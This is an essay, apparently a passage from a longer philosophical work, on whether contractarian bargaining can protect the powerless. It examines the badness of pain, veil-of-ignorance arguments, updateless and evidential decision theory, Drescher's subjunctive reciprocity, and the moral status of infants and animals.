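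Suppose a deer is dying of burns in a forest fire, a hundred miles from the nearest person. If pain is primitively bad, the deer is in a bad state, but nobody has violated a duty. Nagel's main claim is that anyone has a reason to *want* pain to stop. A reason to do something about it is a further step, and Darwall would add that a duty somebody may enforce is another. Crisp suggests we might do without reasons and actions altogether. Instead of saying that someone has a reason to free a prisoner, we could say that it would be better if the prisoner were no longer suffering.

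These gaps are wide in the forest but narrow on the farm. The strong man is causing the pain, he can end it at once, and he would lose only some amusement. If he has any reason to care about the pain, he has hardly any reason to continue. It may still be unclear whether he *owes* it to the weak man to stop, but there would be a reason against the torment that did not come from any bargain, and a strict contractarian cannot admit that.

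A more serious reply is that people can care about suffering without thinking that everyone must. A woman might give half her income to burn wards, campaign against cruel traps and gladly help to lock up the strong man, while believing that these acts express what she and others like her care about. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view. She may protect the weak man as well as any realist would, but she cannot say that the strong man, who doesn't care, has overlooked a reason that applies to him anyway.

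In the Tanner Lectures, Nagel answers two common reasons for doubting that values are objective. J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would have to be strange things, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replies that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who considers the pain objectively has a reason to want it to stop, not an extra ingredient in the world. Other sceptics point out how much cultures disagree about morality. Nagel answers that people disagree most when their interests are at stake, as they did over evolution and whether the earth moves, and interests are at stake almost everywhere in ethics. This reply conflicts with Sinhababu's argument, which relies on moral disagreement to discredit every source of moral belief except introspection.

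Nagel's point about interests is useful against the bargaining view. If the powerful gain from believing that the suffering of the weak does not matter, their belief is poor evidence that it is true. But his replies only defend the possibility that there are reasons of this kind. The strong man can still say that he has considered the matter carefully and sees none. Nagel has no proof that he is wrong, and thinks we can't expect one, just as we can't expect a proof that the external world exists.

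### Why utilitarianism does not follow yet

Even if all pain is bad and gives everyone a reason to prevent it, utilitarians must also assume that happiness counts, that different people's welfare can be added together, and that everyone is required to produce the largest total.

The first difficulty is whether to add different people's pain together. Suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller. She can use it all to end the pain of one patient, whose pain is 15, or divide it to end the pain of two patients, whose pain is 10 each. A utilitarian would divide the dose because that relieves 20 units of pain rather than 15. Someone who thinks the worst-off patient has the strongest claim would give it all to the first. Both agree that everyone's pain is bad, so that premise cannot settle which of them is right. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding, but it relies on premises about gambles and about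 what is better for everyone, and it does not determine how much weight each person's welfare should get.

One can accept that suffering gives us a reason to relieve it without accepting that we must do as much good as possible. Suppose the nurse has finished a twelve-hour shift, and staying another hour would relieve slightly more suffering than her own tiredness would cause. She has a reason to stay. Utilitarians also think it would be wrong for her to go home if staying would produce the best result overall.

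Utilitarians also have to deny that anything else can outweigh the total. Suppose the patient whose pain is 15 brought the painkiller from home, and the nurse could take it while he slept and give it to the other two. Taking it would leave less pain in total, but many people think she should leave it because it is his. Nagel insists that pain is bad whoever feels it, but he does not think ethics can rest on agent-neutral values alone. He compares the idea that every reason is agent-neutral with the idea that everything real is physical, and thinks neither assumption is justified.

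Crisp defends a weaker principle, that there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness *other things being equal*. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that if two acts involve exactly the same injustice and one produces more happiness, this counts in its favour. He leaves open whether rights, desert or loyalty to one's friends outweigh happiness in other cases. He also thinks philosophers should suspend judgment between such theories because they disagree about them so persistently.

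The weaker principle is enough to count against what happens on the farm, where no right, promise or friendship counts in favor of the torment. So a critic of the bargaining view need not be a utilitarian. She can think that the nurse should leave the painkiller alone and may go home at the end of her shift, and still hold that the weak man's pain is bad even though he can do nothing about it. A contractarian will not refute her by listing the unwelcome consequences of utilitarianism.

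### Giving suffering priority

Some philosophers think that suffering matters more than happiness. In an introduction to *suffering-focused ethics*, Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding use the term for views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. *Strong negative utilitarians* want to minimize suffering and give no weight to happiness. Weaker versions give happiness some weight but generally put suffering first. Others combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights or virtues. In 1979, Ohlsson proposed a principle that forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if it means that someone else dies or suffers unbearably.

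Ordinary utilitarianism can approve of the torment if enough people enjoy watching it. Suppose the strong man broadcasts an evening of it to a million people, each of whom gains 0.001 units of enjoyment, while the weak man loses 100. Together the viewers gain 1,000 units. If no harmless programme would please them as much and there are no other effects, a utilitarian must approve. By contrast, a strong negative utilitarian counts only the weak man's loss of 100, and Ohlsson's principle rules out the broadcast however large the audience becomes.

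Knutsson and Vinding give several reasons for this priority. Severe suffering has a victim, who may find it unbearable and think that nothing could make up for it. An animal, or a person in too much distress to think, cannot consent to it. Failing to make a contented person happier has no victim and leaves nothing urgent undone. People call a famine an emergency, but not a shortage of ecstasy. They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, and they describe empty space as flawless, with nothing missing from it. They add that one can give priority to suffering without accepting this view.

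Thomas Hurka objects that strong negative utilitarianism, which counts every pain and no happiness, has absurd consequences. It would favour no world at all over a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. This is a powerful objection to that view, but it does not apply to views that give happiness some weight, or that give priority only to severe suffering.

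A view that counts only suffering, and not happiness, still faces the problem of adding. Someone who wants to minimize *total* suffering must allow that enough toothaches could be worse than one person's torture, and that it could be right to torture him to prevent them. They can avoid this by holding that no number of mild pains is as bad as a severe one. But then they have to say where severe suffering begins, and why an hour of pain just above that line matters more than any number of hours just below it.

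## Bargaining across possible worlds

The weak man on the farm gets nothing from a bargain because both men know which of them is strong. If they had to settle the rules before they knew, each would have a selfish reason to protect whoever turned out to be weak. This is the idea behind the veil of ignorance. It seems to lead from self-interest to impartiality, but someone who already knows he is strong can ask why he should care what he would have agreed to before he knew.

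### Choosing rules before knowing one's place

Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who ranks societies and believes he is equally likely to be anyone in them, with that person's tastes and place. If there are n people, he multiplies each person's utility by 1/n and adds the results, which gives the average utility. If the number of people is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total, so the observer agrees with the utilitarian. The equal chances also supply the equal weights that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem left open. The observer still needs a common unit of utility to compare being Ann with being Bob.

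Rawls gives his choosers less information. Behind his veil, they have no basis for estimating how likely they are to be landowners or servants, so they cannot calculate what to expect on average. Rawls argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow inequalities of wealth and position only if these benefited the worst-off. He thinks this caution makes sense because the choosers care little about gains above a decent minimum, and because other principles might leave them in a situation they could not bear.

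Suppose ten people can live under an arrangement that gives nine of them 100 and the tenth 10, or under one that gives everybody 20. Harsanyi's observer picks the first because its average is higher, 91 against 20, while someone choosing for the worst-off picks the second. Harsanyi objected that people who always guarded against the worst possible outcome would never cross a street. That is a good objection to such caution in everyday life, but Rawls recommends it only for a choice with these unusual features. It is less clear why the choosers should do without probabilities. If they know that nine places in ten are good, and nothing makes one place likelier than another, it seems reasonable to estimate a one in ten chance of the bad place, so Rawls also has to hide from them how many places are good.

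This dispute doesn't affect the verdict in the farm case. If an evening of torment is worth 1 to the strong man and −100 to the weak man, the average is −49.5 and the worse-off man gets −100. Without the torment both men get 0, so Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's choosers would both forbid it.

In *The Invisible Nation*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives an example in which people really do not know what position they will be in. Every day a runaway trolley threatens ten people, and the driver can divert it onto a track with one person. Eleven people wake up knowing that they will be on the tracks, but not where. Each has a 91 per cent chance of surviving if the driver diverts the trolley, and a 9 per cent chance if she does not. Alexander thinks they would all agree that whoever ends up alone will waive his right to life and shout for her to divert it. Someone who considered only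 the worst position could not choose, because at least one person dies either way. He would also have to consider the second-worst position, where a person survives only if the driver diverts the trolley.

Alexander then returns to the school where Jocks bully Nerds who have nothing to offer them. He suggests asking the children at age two, before they know which group they will join. If bullying hurts its victims more than it pleases the bullies, the toddlers should all sign a pact against it. But if white children are bullying black children, the white toddlers can answer that they already know they are white. So he proposes asking them in the womb, where it is too dark to see skin colour. Alexander is half joking, but the pact does have to come before anyone knows whether he has an advantage.

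### A king who has signed nothing

Nobody makes agreements before birth, when they don't yet know what position they will hold. Suppose a king has absolute power and nobody can overthrow him. One of his subjects tells him that the king would have agreed to limits on kings if he had not known which of them would wear the crown. The king can grant this and still ask what it has to do with him, since he does know and never made such an agreement.

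For Rawls, the veil of ignorance expresses the conviction that people are free and equal, and that an accident of birth gives nobody a better claim. He can give the king this answer without appealing to the king's own interests, but a contractarian has to appeal to them.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, a speculative April Fools' Day post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines a different appeal, made by a poor person to a rich one. The poor person says that before God decided which of them would be rich, he resolved to give charity if he turned out to be the rich one, provided he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. He then asks whether the rich person will give. Alexander admits that he is passing over some awkward questions, including whether the poor person can really predict the rich person's thoughts and whether he really made his resolution before he knew he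 was poor.

People have tried to fill this gap with updateless choice, evidential cooperation, and Gary Drescher's argument about acting as one would wish others to act. These ideas are easy to confuse, but they require different things of the king, and only one depends on other worlds existing.

### Updateless choice

Vladimir Nesov set out the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have handed over $100 after tails. Omega explains this, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

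Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. You did not know, so all that can make you pay is your own way of deciding. An updateless chooser pays, because he acts on the policy that was best before he learned how the coin landed.

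An updateless chooser still acts on what he learns. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, gives the example of biting into a foul apple. Anyone planning in advance would decide to throw the apple away if it tasted foul, so the updateless chooser throws it away like everyone else. He behaves differently only in unusual cases, where what he would do after one result affects what he gets after another.

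One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, one of them the winner, and each costs $100. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you and picks the wrong one. Most people would pay Bob back. But other readers pointed out that you will see Bob again and may want more such favours from him, whereas Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again.

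This argument does not require the other world to exist. Nesov adds the assumption that the coin landed tails in practically every world, so that nobody anywhere collects the $10,000. You don't have to care about other people either, but the argument does require you to give an outcome you know did not happen the weight it had before you knew.

Alexander applies the idea to superintelligent AIs that control different universes and agree to pursue a weighted average of all their values. The weaker AIs have less to contribute, so their values might get less weight. But if each AI considers that it might have been weak, they may give the weak more weight. Alexander thinks this could lead them to maximize the total utility of everyone in the pact, much as a utilitarian would.

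If the king thinks the crown could just as easily have gone to his subject, he can reason similarly. But Omega rewards you because it predicts what you would do, and nobody has told the king that his subject would have spared him in return. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that updateless choice helps one person act consistently across different possible situations, but does not establish coordination between people who have never thought about each other. The king needs a further reason to believe his subject would have followed the same policy.

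Updateless choice does not protect victims, either, unless the chooser cares about them or might have been in their place. Another of Nesov's readers imagined Omega asking for fifteen murders instead of $100, in return for an enormous benefit if the coin had landed the other way, and someone replied that he would commit the murders.

### Evidential cooperation

The king's choice might be linked to other people's choices through the way they reason. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who think alike can cooperate without communicating, an idea he called *superrationality*. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), explains it with a game for 20 people who know that they think alike about such puzzles. Each privately chooses either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives himself $5.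 If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you, in identical rooms. You cannot influence them, but they will certainly choose what you choose, so you will get $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you don't. Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate. If the others merely resemble you, your choice is weaker evidence about theirs. Cooperating still costs you $5, but if the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by c when you cooperate than when you don't, you can expect 38c dollars more from them. You should then cooperate if c is more than about 0.13.

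Hofstadter compared this to doing arithmetic. Children who divide 507 by 13 do not choose the answer, and they can expect other competent children to get the same one. But when he tried a similar game on his friends, the early replies strongly favoured defecting. Some of those who cooperated did so for other reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and another friend did not want an international journal to record that he had defected.

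A player called Dennis should not expect to do better with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to make an exception for him, and if he makes one for himself, that is evidence that a player called Dana will make one for herself. For the same reason, the king should be suspicious of any rule that he would like everybody except kings to follow.

When two agents reason alike, one agent's choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Oesterheld thinks this evidence is usually too weak to matter between people on Earth, who have better evidence about one another. But the universe may be large enough to contain a vast number of agents who reason as we do. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society with art and science,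 which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares only about art may live in a world full of interesting things where people are miserable, and could relieve their misery while giving up little art. If the two reason alike, her choice to create the society is evidence that the art lover will choose to reduce suffering.

This argument, unlike Nesov's, requires the other agents to exist. Oesterheld thinks they probably do, because some standard theories in cosmology imply that space is infinite. It also requires us to care what happens where they live. A king who cares only about his own comfort gains nothing if kings in distant galaxies become merciful, even if his own mercy is strong evidence that they will.

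In the discussion of *Counterfactual trade*, one participant suggested that a person might act as if she were trading with an imaginary partner instead of a distant one, because other real people do the same and all of them do better for it. Somebody objected that games inside one's own mind have nothing to do with trades with anyone else. The objection seems right if the partner is purely imaginary, but the suggestion still relies on real people who act the same way.

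One can have reason to help people who cannot help in return. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, each player in a long line can give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for himself. Nobody can repay the player before him. But if the players do not know their positions and reason in the same way, each can expect the player before him to do what he does, so each should give. The leader of an advanced civilization might be in a similar position if she discovers a primitive one and her advisers urge her to destroy it and take its resources. She has a reason to refuse if she does not know whether someone more advanced will one day discover her own civilization.

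The argument fails if everyone knows the order. The first player on the ladder has nobody before him, so he keeps the $2. The second can work this out and keeps his too, and so on, much as Alexander's hundred men refused one after another to sign their pact. Knowing what the others will do also defeats the argument. If a postal worker reliably tells you that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect, your own choice is no longer evidence about theirs.

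Evidential and updateless reasoning give different answers here. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, evidential decision theory implies you should keep your $100 once you know the coin landed tails, because paying would not be evidence of anything good. The king is like the first player on the ladder. If he knows that nobody stands above him, evidence about other people's choices gives him no reason for mercy unless he is also updateless or cares about people elsewhere who are in someone's power.

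### Drescher's argument

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, offers a more direct argument in *Good and Real* (2006). He thinks people should act as they would selfishly want everyone in a similar position to act. If a person concludes that an act is best in his situation, others who reason correctly in relevantly similar situations would conclude the same, although his act does not cause theirs. Oesterheld notes that Drescher calls this "subjunctive reciprocity". It resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everybody to follow, except that Drescher appeals to selfish wants.

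Suppose the king decides that the best thing to do with people who cannot resist him is to crush them. By the same reasoning, someone far stronger than the king would decide to crush the king. He does not want that, so he has a reason to choose differently.

Drescher also applies this kind of reasoning to a single life. A woman who cares only about her present experiences has no obvious reason to save for her old age, because her older self can never repay her. But her older self depends on her just as she depended on her younger self. She would have wanted her younger self to save, and this gives her a reason to save now.

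Drescher's argument does not require other worlds to exist. His book discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, but he does not connect it to this argument. The king only has to care how stronger people would treat him, not about distant strangers. If he might meet someone stronger, this is ordinary prudence about his future. But if he is certain that he never will, he has to give weight to what would have happened in a situation he will never face, which is much the same as what updateless choice requires.

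Bayesian Investor, a blog that defends a similar view of morality as a set of deals, calls Drescher's idea of subjunctive relations confused and prefers to explain such cases with a causal model. A harder problem is deciding who counts as being in a similar position. The king may say that he is in the position of someone with no superior, and that he is happy for everyone in that position to crush anyone they like, since none of them can reach him. The reply to Dennis, that Dana could make the same exception for herself, worked because Dennis needed Dana's money, but the king needs nothing from any other king. Drescher has to insist that the relevant similarity is between the stronger and the weaker party in each pair, and the king can ask why he should describe his situation that way.

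### The strong man's evening in two worlds

An act that benefits the person who does it by 1 and harms its victim by 100 shows how much these arguments require. Suppose that in one possible world a man is strong and can torment his counterpart, and in another their positions are reversed. Let p be the chance that he is the weak one, before he knows which world he is in.

If his counterpart would follow the same policy as he does, a policy of torment is worth

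(1 − p) − 100p

to him, and a policy of restraint is worth 0. Restraint is therefore better when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/101. Even a man who was 98 per cent sure of being strong should choose restraint, because torment would gain him 0.98 on average and cost him 2.

With p at one half, restraint is better for any act that costs the victim more than it is worth to the person who does it. For these two men, that is exactly the utilitarian's rule. But this assumes that the counterpart's policy always matches his own. Suppose instead that his own restraint only raises the chance of his counterpart's restraint by c. He still gives up 1 − p, but he gains only 100pc, so restraint pays when

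100pc > 1 − p

| Chance of being the weak man, p | c must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

If the man has a 5 per cent chance of being weak, he gives up 0.95 by holding back. If c is 0.1, he gains only 0.5 in return and should go ahead with the torment. If c is 0.2, he gains 1 and should hold back.

The meaning of the letters depends on the argument. For an updateless chooser, p is the probability he would have assigned to being weak before he knew whether he was. For Drescher, p is the chance of facing somebody stronger, or the weight the man should give to that possibility. In both arguments, c depends on how similarly his counterpart reasons.

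In evidential cooperation, the man already knows that he is strong, so p is a share of people instead of a probability. The relevant group is everyone, here and elsewhere, who is either strong or at someone else's mercy and whose welfare he cares about as much as his own. p is the fraction of that group who are at someone else's mercy. If he cares only about himself, p is zero, and no value of c is high enough.

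### Keeping a policy that has stopped paying

The king may accept the calculation and still refuse to act on it. Restraint was the best policy for someone who did not know whether he would be king. But this king knows that he is, has never been in that position of uncertainty, and sees no reason to follow a policy meant for someone who was. The objection recalls Carlsmith's doubts about Principle P, though an updateless chooser at least appeals to the agent's own uncertainty and not to just any disposition that could have been beneficial.

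Oesterheld mainly defends updateless choice by pointing out that people would commit to it if they had the chance. That is a good reason to become updateless before the next coin toss, but a much weaker one for a king who never had the chance to commit. Oesterheld describes the arguments that do not depend on commitment as more complicated and not well established.

Another defence of paying is that people should be consistent. Someone who plans before the toss to pay Omega, and then refuses, has failed to carry out his own plan. But a reader of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a *sophisticated* chooser can avoid this without paying, because he foresees that he will refuse and so never plans to pay. A second reader answers that this chooser would turn himself into someone who pays if he could alter himself before the toss, so by his own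 standards he should choose differently. That is true, but it matters before the toss, and the king is choosing after it.

Supporters of paying can also change the game so that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result too. Someone who ignores what did not happen refuses either way and gets nothing, while someone who pays either way ends up $9,900 better off. So a person can lose real money by ignoring what he would have done. But the king's case is different, because he would be rewarded only in a world where he is not king, while the payer is rewarded in the actual world.

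Soto has a different worry, which applies even to people who accept updateless choice. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver will swerve when he sees that the other won't, he avoids a crash, but the other has no reason to swerve once he knows this. A driver who commits to going straight avoids being exploited, but if both do this, they crash. Every agent has to decide which information its actions will depend on, and Soto argues that no rule settles this for every agent regardless of its initial beliefs.

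The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees but says the problem remains, because agents that start with different beliefs will want different responses and may fail to coordinate. A king and a subject who are both updateless could therefore still end up fighting, for example if the king has bound himself to a pact that gives him half the harvest and the subject to one that gives the king a tenth.

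### How closely unlike people's choices go together

The strong man's counterpart may be gentler than him, care about different things, or never have heard of decision theory. Hofstadter's friends were all clever, knew him, and had read the same letter, and they still reasoned in different ways. If someone holds back because of an argument about distant agents, his choice is evidence only about others who would consider that argument. Oesterheld accepts that a person cannot usefully cooperate in this way with people who laugh at superrationality.

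Oesterheld answers that large numbers can make up for weak correlations between agents' choices. Suppose 99.99 per cent of the agents in the universe ignore such arguments, but a billion of the others each become 1 per cent more likely to cooperate if you do. You can then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Your choice could in principle be evidence that others will do the opposite, but he shows that this effect is limited. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the covariances between a typical agent's choice and everyone else's cannot add up to less than −1/4, however many agents there are. With a million agents, they can add up to almost 250,000.

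Large numbers help less than this suggests, because the strong man's choice is also evidence about his near copies. Suppose there are M of them, all strong and all sure to choose as he does, and N people he cares about equally who are in the power of someone less like him. If he holds back, his copies lose M evenings of amusement in total, and the others gain 100Nc on average. Holding back is worthwhile when 100Nc is greater than M. In a universe twice as large, M and N both double and the answer stays the same. The result therefore depends on how c compares with the ratio of strong to weak, as in the calculation with two worlds.

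A further difficulty, raised in later work on evidential cooperation, is that distant agents do not face the same options. Everyone in Hofstadter's game can see which choice is cooperative, but it is not obvious what a different kind of civilization would have to do to match a king who spares his subjects. Proponents hope that agents everywhere can settle on one simple commitment, to advance the combined values of all who make the same commitment. Sceptics reply that intending to do this is not the same as doing it, and that the king's decision when he has to give something up may be very weak evidence of what agents in other galaxies decide. Another problem arises if distant agents already know what he will do, because his choice then gives them no new information, as with the postal worker's forecast.

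An infinite universe would contain as many counterparts as anyone could want, but it might also make their choices impossible to affect. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that an infinite universe plausibly contains every finite history that the laws of physics allow. If you help a woman called Ayumi, perhaps two thirds of your duplicates elsewhere will help hers, and the rest will not. Knutzen thinks physical laws fix that proportion, so your choice makes Ayumi better off but leaves the moral quality of the world as a whole unchanged.

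Knutzen directs this argument against the view that ethics is about improving the universe from no particular standpoint, but it also seems to threaten evidential cooperation. A defender can answer that you do not know the proportion in advance, and that your helping Ayumi is evidence that it is high. Your choice is then good news about the universe, though it changes nothing outside your part of it. Many philosophers deny that such good news is a reason to act.

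### Causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act with the best effects. The strong man's restraint has no effect on his counterpart, so if he cares only about himself, he should not hold back. Likewise, a selfish player in the 20-player game should defect even against exact copies of himself.

Philosophers usually debate this using Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is already in the closed one. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking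 one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

Causal theorists can also point to cases where acting on evidence seems foolish. Suppose people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because a certain gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum is evidence of having the gene, but everybody should chew it because it lowers the risk of death in both groups. If the strong man's restraint is only a sign of how his counterpart would behave, perhaps he should likewise ignore that evidence when deciding what to do.

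Oesterheld gives two answers. First, the gene influences people's taste for gum, but someone who decides after reading the research is not simply following that taste, so she may learn nothing about her genes from her decision. Second, two people who reason alike make matching choices because they are working out the same problem, as two calculators give the same result for the same sum, and not because one gene causes both choices. This second answer is persuasive for exact copies, but less so for two farmers who happen to think about power in roughly the same way.

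A causal theorist can sometimes get the benefits of cooperation by committing to it in advance. If he learns that someone will copy him tonight and make him play against the copies tomorrow, he should bind himself now to cooperate, because this will cause the copies to cooperate too. This commitment does not help with agents who already exist elsewhere, because nothing he does can affect them.

No experiment can settle whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. If you cooperate with your copy and both of you do well, the causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you would have done even better by defecting. Some defenders of evidential cooperation therefore suggest treating kindness as a wager. If causal decision theory is right, you lose only a little by being kind unnecessarily, but if it is wrong, your choice may be linked to those of a vast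 number of other agents. This gives a reason for kindness to someone who is unsure which theory is right and cares what happens in distant worlds, but not to a strong man who cares only about his evenings on the farm.

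## Which powerless beings a bargain across possible worlds protects

The weak man on the farm can reason, so in a world where he was the strong one, he could decide how to treat his companion, and he might reach that decision in the same way as his tormentor does here. An updateless strong man then has a reason to spare him, even though the weak man has no money, skill or friends. But the reason depends on c, the amount by which the strong man's restraint raises the chance that his counterpart would hold back too.

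If the weak man is a bully who would torment the strong man whatever happened here, c is zero and the strong man gains nothing by sparing him. The same is true if the weak man is a saint who would spare the strong man whatever happened here. The bargain therefore protects only people whose own mercy is conditional, although bullies and saints feel pain like everyone else.

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) offers a way round this. He points out that the person you help need not be the person whose help you want, because your choice about one person may match a different person's choice about you. The strong man could spare the saint because he wants someone stronger to spare him. This extends mercy to more people, but only if the strong man gives some weight to the possibility of meeting someone stronger.

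### Infants and people who can no longer reason

An infant has no policy that the strong man's policy could match. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers considers protecting infants through the adults they will become. If hurting a baby harms the later adult, the adult can object. Killing is harder to rule out this way, because a dead baby never becomes an adult. Carruthers says a contractualist could add that it is wrong to prevent a rational agent from coming into existence, but he notes this would affect the contractualist's view of abortion and contraception.

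A bargain across worlds does somewhat better, because a baby who dies here may grow up in another world and have power there. The same is true of every child a couple could have conceived but didn't, so someone has to decide whether these possible people are parties too. Alexander wrote in his post on Slate Star Codex that he had no desire to be brought into existence if he did not already exist, so he would not feel bound to sign a pact to create others. In a comment, Carl Shulman rewrote the passage so that an aristocrat says the same about raising people from the peasantry. Alexander replied that he would want riches if he lacked them, which seems a fair difference between the two cases. Shulman complained more broadly that most of the post's conclusions depended on odd decision rules or on whom Alexander let into the original position, and the case of infants supports his complaint.

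*The Unity of the Moral Domain* argues that infants count morally because of what they already are. On Fix's Kantian account, a newborn has an undeveloped capacity for practical reason, just as it has a capacity for speech that a rock lacks. Fix says the same capacity gives moral status to his grandmother, who has dementia, and his severely disabled cousin. This would protect a fatally ill baby without appealing to other possible worlds. But it doesn't help the bargaining theorist, because a being with only an undeveloped capacity makes no choices that could correlate with the strong man's.

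The theorist might appeal instead to the fact that every adult was once a baby in the power of adults. Raising children resembles Oesterheld's donation ladder, where each player gives to the next and hopes that the one before him did the same. But unlike the players, an adult already knows that somebody looked after him. Drescher thinks this need not matter, and he uses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to show why. You can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and you know that the predictor put the million there only because it foresaw that you would leave the thousand. Drescher says you should leave it, although he admits this is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. Even if he is right, the parents who fed you had not predicted how you would treat babies, so your reason to care for babies is weaker than your reason to leave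 the thousand.

People who have lost their reason are easier to include, because anyone might lose theirs. Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, remarks that a person who has just chosen the rules could be hit by a bus. Carruthers objects that many people hope someone will kill them quickly if they become senile, and that a patient with none of my memories, desires or character may not be me. But people who say they would rather die than be senile are not asking to be tormented. And most people would dread being tortured next year even if they knew they would lose their memories first, so self-interest probably extends further than Carruthers allows.

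It does not cover people disabled from birth, since a healthy adult cannot end up in that position. Rawls has his choosers represent whole family lines, which would include every human being, but Carruthers points out that people who know they will never have children could reasonably reject this in a contract like Scanlon's. He argues instead from a slippery slope. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow adult from a severely disabled one, so he thinks that if people had rights in proportion to their ability to reason, the unscrupulous would soon find reasons to take rights away from anyone they considered deviant. This may be good policy, but it protects disabled people for the sake of everybody else.

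### Animals behind the veil

A tiger can have power over a man, in this world or another. But whether it eats him depends on how hungry it is, not on reasoning like his. So sparing a caged tiger in this world gives him no reason to expect better treatment from a tiger that corners him in another.

Animals might still benefit if powerful agents elsewhere care about them. Suppose a farmer would lose 1 unit of value by no longer mistreating his hens, and a distant agent who loves hens could do something worth 5 units to him. The farmer should stop if that makes the agent's help more likely by over 20 percentage points, provided he cares what happens so far away. The hens' pain is not part of this calculation. If the distant agents care only about parrots, the farmer has no reason to change, much as the weak man on the farm had no protection once his aunt lost interest.

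The same dependence appears in Boonin-Vail's *Contractarianism Gone Wild*. Carruthers had allowed that the feelings of animal lovers count against beating a dog in the street, but thought that people upset by factory farms could be told not to think about them. Boonin-Vail replies that someone choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance does not know whether she will be a person who can't help thinking about them. She will forbid factory farming, because allowing it risks serious distress, while forbidding it risks having tomato sauce instead of meat sauce. This is a good reply to Carruthers on his own terms, but it protects the hens only because their treatment distresses other people.

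Hens would be parties in their own right only if the chooser counted a hen as someone he might have been. Philosophers have debated this for decades in connection with Rawls. One suggestion is to have some of the choosers represent animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will. Carruthers objects that these representatives would have no reason to accept less than equal rights for animals, which is more than most people would grant, and that mountains and old buildings could have representatives too. His main objection is that the suggestion is arbitrary, since its only purpose is to secure moral standing for animals. He adds that it would make the theory circular, because morality would consist of rules chosen by people who already believed that animals matter.

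The American philosopher Tom Regan suggested hiding the choosers' species from them along with their sex and class. Carruthers grants that people can set aside knowledge of their species when they reason about rules. But he replies that on a contractualist view, rational agents construct morality so that they can live together and justify themselves to one another. If the rules protected animals equally, he argues, it would no longer be clear where moral ideas came from or why anyone should care about morality. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, he adds that sex differs from species because women can object to rules that favour men, while rational agents trying to agree on rules have no reason to reject ones that leave animals out.

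Rowlands thinks Rawls's own reasoning leads to Regan's conclusion. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's talents and social class from them because nobody did anything to deserve these. But nobody did anything to deserve being human or being able to reason, so the veil should hide these too. Rowlands agrees that whoever chooses the rules must be rational, but denies that the rules must therefore protect only rational beings. He imagines a soul between lives. God lets it choose the moral rules of the world it is about to enter, but won't tell it which body it will have. A single soul can make this choice, so there is no need for several parties of roughly equal power. Rowlands regards the demand for equal power as a leftover from Hobbes. He also points out that Rawls called the capacity for moral personality *sufficient* for equal justice and left open whether it was necessary.

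One objection is that nobody deserves to be sentient either, so the soul would have to consider that it might become a rock. Rowlands answers that the veil only restricts how people reason and does not describe anything that could happen. Another possible answer is that nothing can go badly for a rock, so the possibility of becoming one would not change the soul's choice of rules.

Rowlands has the better argument if the veil is meant to remove undeserved advantages. Carruthers's appeal to what rational agents would reject seems only to restate that animals cannot object. But Rowlands starts from a moral belief about desert, and he says that his contract is Kantian and presupposes the equality of those it covers. A king who wants a reason based on his own interests can reject that belief.

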